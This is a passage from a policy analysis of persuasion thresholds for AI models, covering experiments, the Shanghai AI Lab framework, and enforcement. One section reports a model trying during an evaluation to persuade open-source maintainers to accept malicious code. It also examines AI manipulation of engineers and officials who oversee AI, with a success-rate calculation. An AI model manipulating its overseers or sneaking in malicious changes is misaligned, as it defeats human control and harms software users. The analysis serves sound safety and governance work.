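Highly persuasive models could also help charities raise money. In the fourth of the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and invited them to donate some of it to Save the Children. The persuader was either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, Claude raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7. The researchers suggest that cheap, skilled persuasion might help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. A developer that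 withheld every highly persuasive model would prevent these uses along with the harmful ones.

Abilities that developers already test commonly have both helpful and harmful uses, though. A model that finds software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. OpenAI kept Astra's most powerful cyber abilities for trusted testers, and a developer could similarly let known health agencies run large persuasion campaigns while limiting anonymous customers. Political campaigns would be more difficult, because a company that chose which ones to trust would be influencing the contest.

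Hackenburg and colleagues warn of this danger even when campaigns have equal access to the best models, because the company supplying the models could tilt the outcome by deciding which positions they will argue for. In the opening example, the two campaigns' effects cancel out only if the model argues equally well for both. A test should therefore compare how persuasively a model argues opposing sides of the same issue.

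A developer can also measure accuracy before release. In the 2025 study, the March version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts and evidence, the prompt that made it most persuasive, and 78% of the time with other prompts. Audiences are a poor safeguard against false claims. In the 2026 experiments, false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had lied.

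A threshold based on both persuasion and accuracy would distinguish a truthful health adviser from a model that persuades people with false claims. It would still miss true facts chosen to mislead and accurate arguments used in a campaign to keep people from voting, which only a rule about use can address.

### Manipulating a few powerful people

Some manipulation can cause harm by reaching only a few people. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) examines how AI systems might persuade the people who develop, contain, oversee and govern AI. In one of its settings, safety research inside a leading AI company, a bad decision by a few staff could weaken the controls on a model. The paper notes that during an evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to convince people on an open-source software project to accept malicious code.

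A test is more useful here, as a second illustrative calculation shows. Suppose a model can persuade 2 in 100 engineers to approve a malicious change. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who approaches 50 engineers has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If the model can persuade 10 in 100, the attacker has about the same chance after approaching only 10 engineers. Almost any user could hold that many conversations, so the danger depends mostly on the success rate.

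Enforcement is also weaker in such cases. Investigators can find patterns across thousands of fake accounts, but a long exchange with one official may look like ordinary correspondence. By the time the developer notices it, the official may already have given up the secret.

The experiments on British policy opinions are a poor guide to this risk. Their participants had little to lose by changing their minds, whereas an engineer or official has professional reasons to refuse and colleagues to consult. Developers would need tests that simulate those jobs, using participants with relevant training and realistic rules and incentives. The five scenarios described by Levy and colleagues could be a starting point. They also call for further studies, partly because opinions differ on how well AI persuasion would work in each setting.

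This argument supports a threshold for targeted manipulation even if one for mass persuasion proves unworkable. Some proposals cover both. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) records support for red lines on manipulation of large populations or of decision-makers in high-stakes situations, though participants did not all agree on the wording.

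### The Shanghai framework

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, has set a numerical threshold for persuasion. It wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can release green models with routine monitoring, while yellow models need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. For red models, developers should halt development, deployment or both until the risk is low enough.

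Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied these zones to recent models from seven companies. For persuasion, the lab recruited 8,913 people to discuss topics such as nuclear energy, self-driving cars and a ban on disposable plastic. Each person rated a statement from 1 to 10, then talked with a model that posed as a helpful assistant while trying to move them towards the opposite view. After more than five turns, they rated the statement again. The success rate was the share of conversations in which the rating moved in the intended direction.

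The laboratory also ran the experiment with an AI model, o4-mini, in place of the human participant. In a second version, o4-mini had to support or oppose a ballot proposal. The laboratory recommended a yellow line at a success rate of 60%. In February 2026 it published results for newer models, tested only against AI voters.

| Test | Range of success rates | Results above 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, human participants | 41.1% to 63.1% | 1 of 9 |
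| 2025, AI voter rating a statement | 49.1% to 93.7% | 8 of 10 |
| 2025, AI voter deciding on a ballot proposal | 56.8% to 97.2% | 20 of 23 |
| 2026, AI voter rating a statement | 82.2% to 98.8% | 10 of 10 |
| 2026, AI voter deciding on a ballot proposal | 65.3% to 94.4% | 10 of 10 |

The laboratory concluded in 2025 that most models were in the yellow zone because they influenced humans effectively. Its figures don't support that reason, because only Claude Sonnet 4 passed 60% with human participants. The conclusion therefore depends on the AI voters. The laboratory found AI voters easier to persuade than people, with an average success rate of 76% compared with 51%, and warned against using them as direct substitutes for people.

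The measure has other weaknesses. It counts a move from 2 to 3 as a success, the same as a move from 2 to 9. The rate also includes people who would have changed their rating after any conversation, which is why Hackenburg and colleagues used control groups. The laboratory chose 60% based on its results, without explaining what harm would become more likely at that level.

The finding seems to have had little practical effect. For models near or above the line, Shanghai AI Lab recommended safety reviews, stricter training and limits on particular uses before further deployment. But other companies had developed all the models it tested, so it couldn't impose these measures, and no developer is known to have restricted a model because of the finding. The lab couldn't test for the red line, which it described as severe or autonomous mass manipulation, because each experiment covered only a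 single session.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reported the February results, in which all ten newer models exceeded 60% on both tests. The old 60% line therefore no longer distinguished between them, and the researchers didn't assign the models to zones for persuasion. The tests also ranked the models differently. ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8 had the lowest success rate of the ten when the AI voter rated statements and the highest when the voter decided on ballot proposals. A developer that ran only one test could have misjudged which model to worry about.

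The researchers responded with a way to train models to resist persuasion, which reduced the average shift in opinion by 62% in one small model and 49% in a larger one. This might protect AI agents that negotiate or make decisions for people, but it doesn't protect human voters.

The Shanghai tests show that an institution can publish a persuasion threshold and apply it to many models. They also show that a precise threshold is of little use unless there is a good reason for choosing it and a developer has agreed to act on the result.

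### Combining tests with enforcement

Version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework explicitly connects the two methods. According to Tse and colleagues, who wrote a companion to it for Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, its measures for the yellow zone include identity checks on users, limits on what a model accepts and produces through its API, and oversight of where and how people deploy it. Developers use the same tools to enforce usage policies, but under the framework a test result determines when they must use them. The EU's code also requires both methods but leaves each company to set its own levels for manipulation.

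Tse and colleagues propose taking reach into account when setting the threshold. A model crosses their threshold when its capabilities, the actors who might misuse it, and the environment in which people will use it together create a risk of more harm than society can withstand. The same model might therefore be acceptable in one country but not in another where people are worse at spotting misinformation.

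Tse and colleagues ask for a "holistic judgment", which fits diffuse harm better than a score alone. But they offer no formula, so a company that wanted to release a model could decide that society was resilient enough. This would be harder if the company had published its assumptions beforehand.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, nearly all the protection has to come before release. Tse and colleagues conclude that thresholds for open models should be lower. They recommend that developers consider staged release, citing GLM-5.3 as an example. Its developer, Z.AI, first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The concern was dual-use risk in general, but a developer could do the same for a model that scored unusually high on persuasion.

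Test results can also help investigators after release. The 2025 and 2026 experiments suggest that models persuade mainly by supplying many factual claims. In the later study, unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for models held to human length and speed. Investigators could therefore look for accounts that instruct a model to fill political conversations with claims. Making replies shorter or slower in suspicious cases might also reduce the effect during an investigation, though an operator might notice and move to another service.

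Investigators' findings should also inform the level a developer sets. If they find that a campaign has held ten times as many conversations as the developer expected, the developer should reconsider that level. Tse and colleagues also recommend periodic reviews of the whole series of releases, to guard against "risk creep" from one model to the next.

### What a usable threshold would have to specify

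The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers' frameworks differ in how they define their thresholds, how often they test and how much margin they leave between a test result and the threshold. For persuasion, these details determine whether a threshold has any effect. The entries below are illustrative, and their numbers are not recommendations.

| What to specify | Illustrative entry for mass political persuasion |
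|---|---|
| The harm | Covert or deceptive influence on voters, with a separate threshold for the manipulation of officials |
| The version tested | The model without refusals, using the most persuasive known instructions and training |
| The measure | The share of people who change their stated vote, compared with a control group, immediately and a month later |
| Accuracy | The share of false claims in the same conversations |
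| Expected reach | The largest number of political conversations that one customer could hold |
| First level | One lasting change per 100 conversations, which triggers closer monitoring and a cap on use |
| Second level | Three lasting changes per 100, which limits access to vetted customers |
| Retesting | After each change in post-training, or when actual use exceeds the forecast |

Such a test would need more participants than developers have usually recruited. Suppose 2 in 100 people in the control group change their stated vote, and 4 in 100 do so after talking to the model. A trial would need about 1,150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If half the effect disappeared within a month, the follow-up survey would need about 3,800 in each group. Google DeepMind's test of Gemini 3 Pro had 610 participants in total. But the 2025 study recruited nearly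 77,000 people, so a leading AI company could recruit several thousand.

The month's delay matters because the immediate effect can overstate the lasting one. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, close to the half that the opening example assumes. A developer in a hurry could release the model to a small group while waiting for the follow-up results.

The developer would also have to name the people who decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, and publish the thresholds before it sees the results. Otherwise it could respond to a high score by raising the threshold, as Google DeepMind's rules on alert thresholds allow in some cases. It could still correct a threshold that proved badly wrong, as long as it explained the change and applied the old threshold until it had done so.

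Expected reach would be the least reliable entry. A developer can count the conversations on its own service but may not recognise which ones are political, and it can't see what a campaign does with text copied elsewhere. It should therefore choose a cautious figure and state in advance how much use would trigger a new assessment. For a model with published weights, the developer couldn't enforce a cap on use and would have to assume that a well-funded campaign could run as many conversations as it could pay for.
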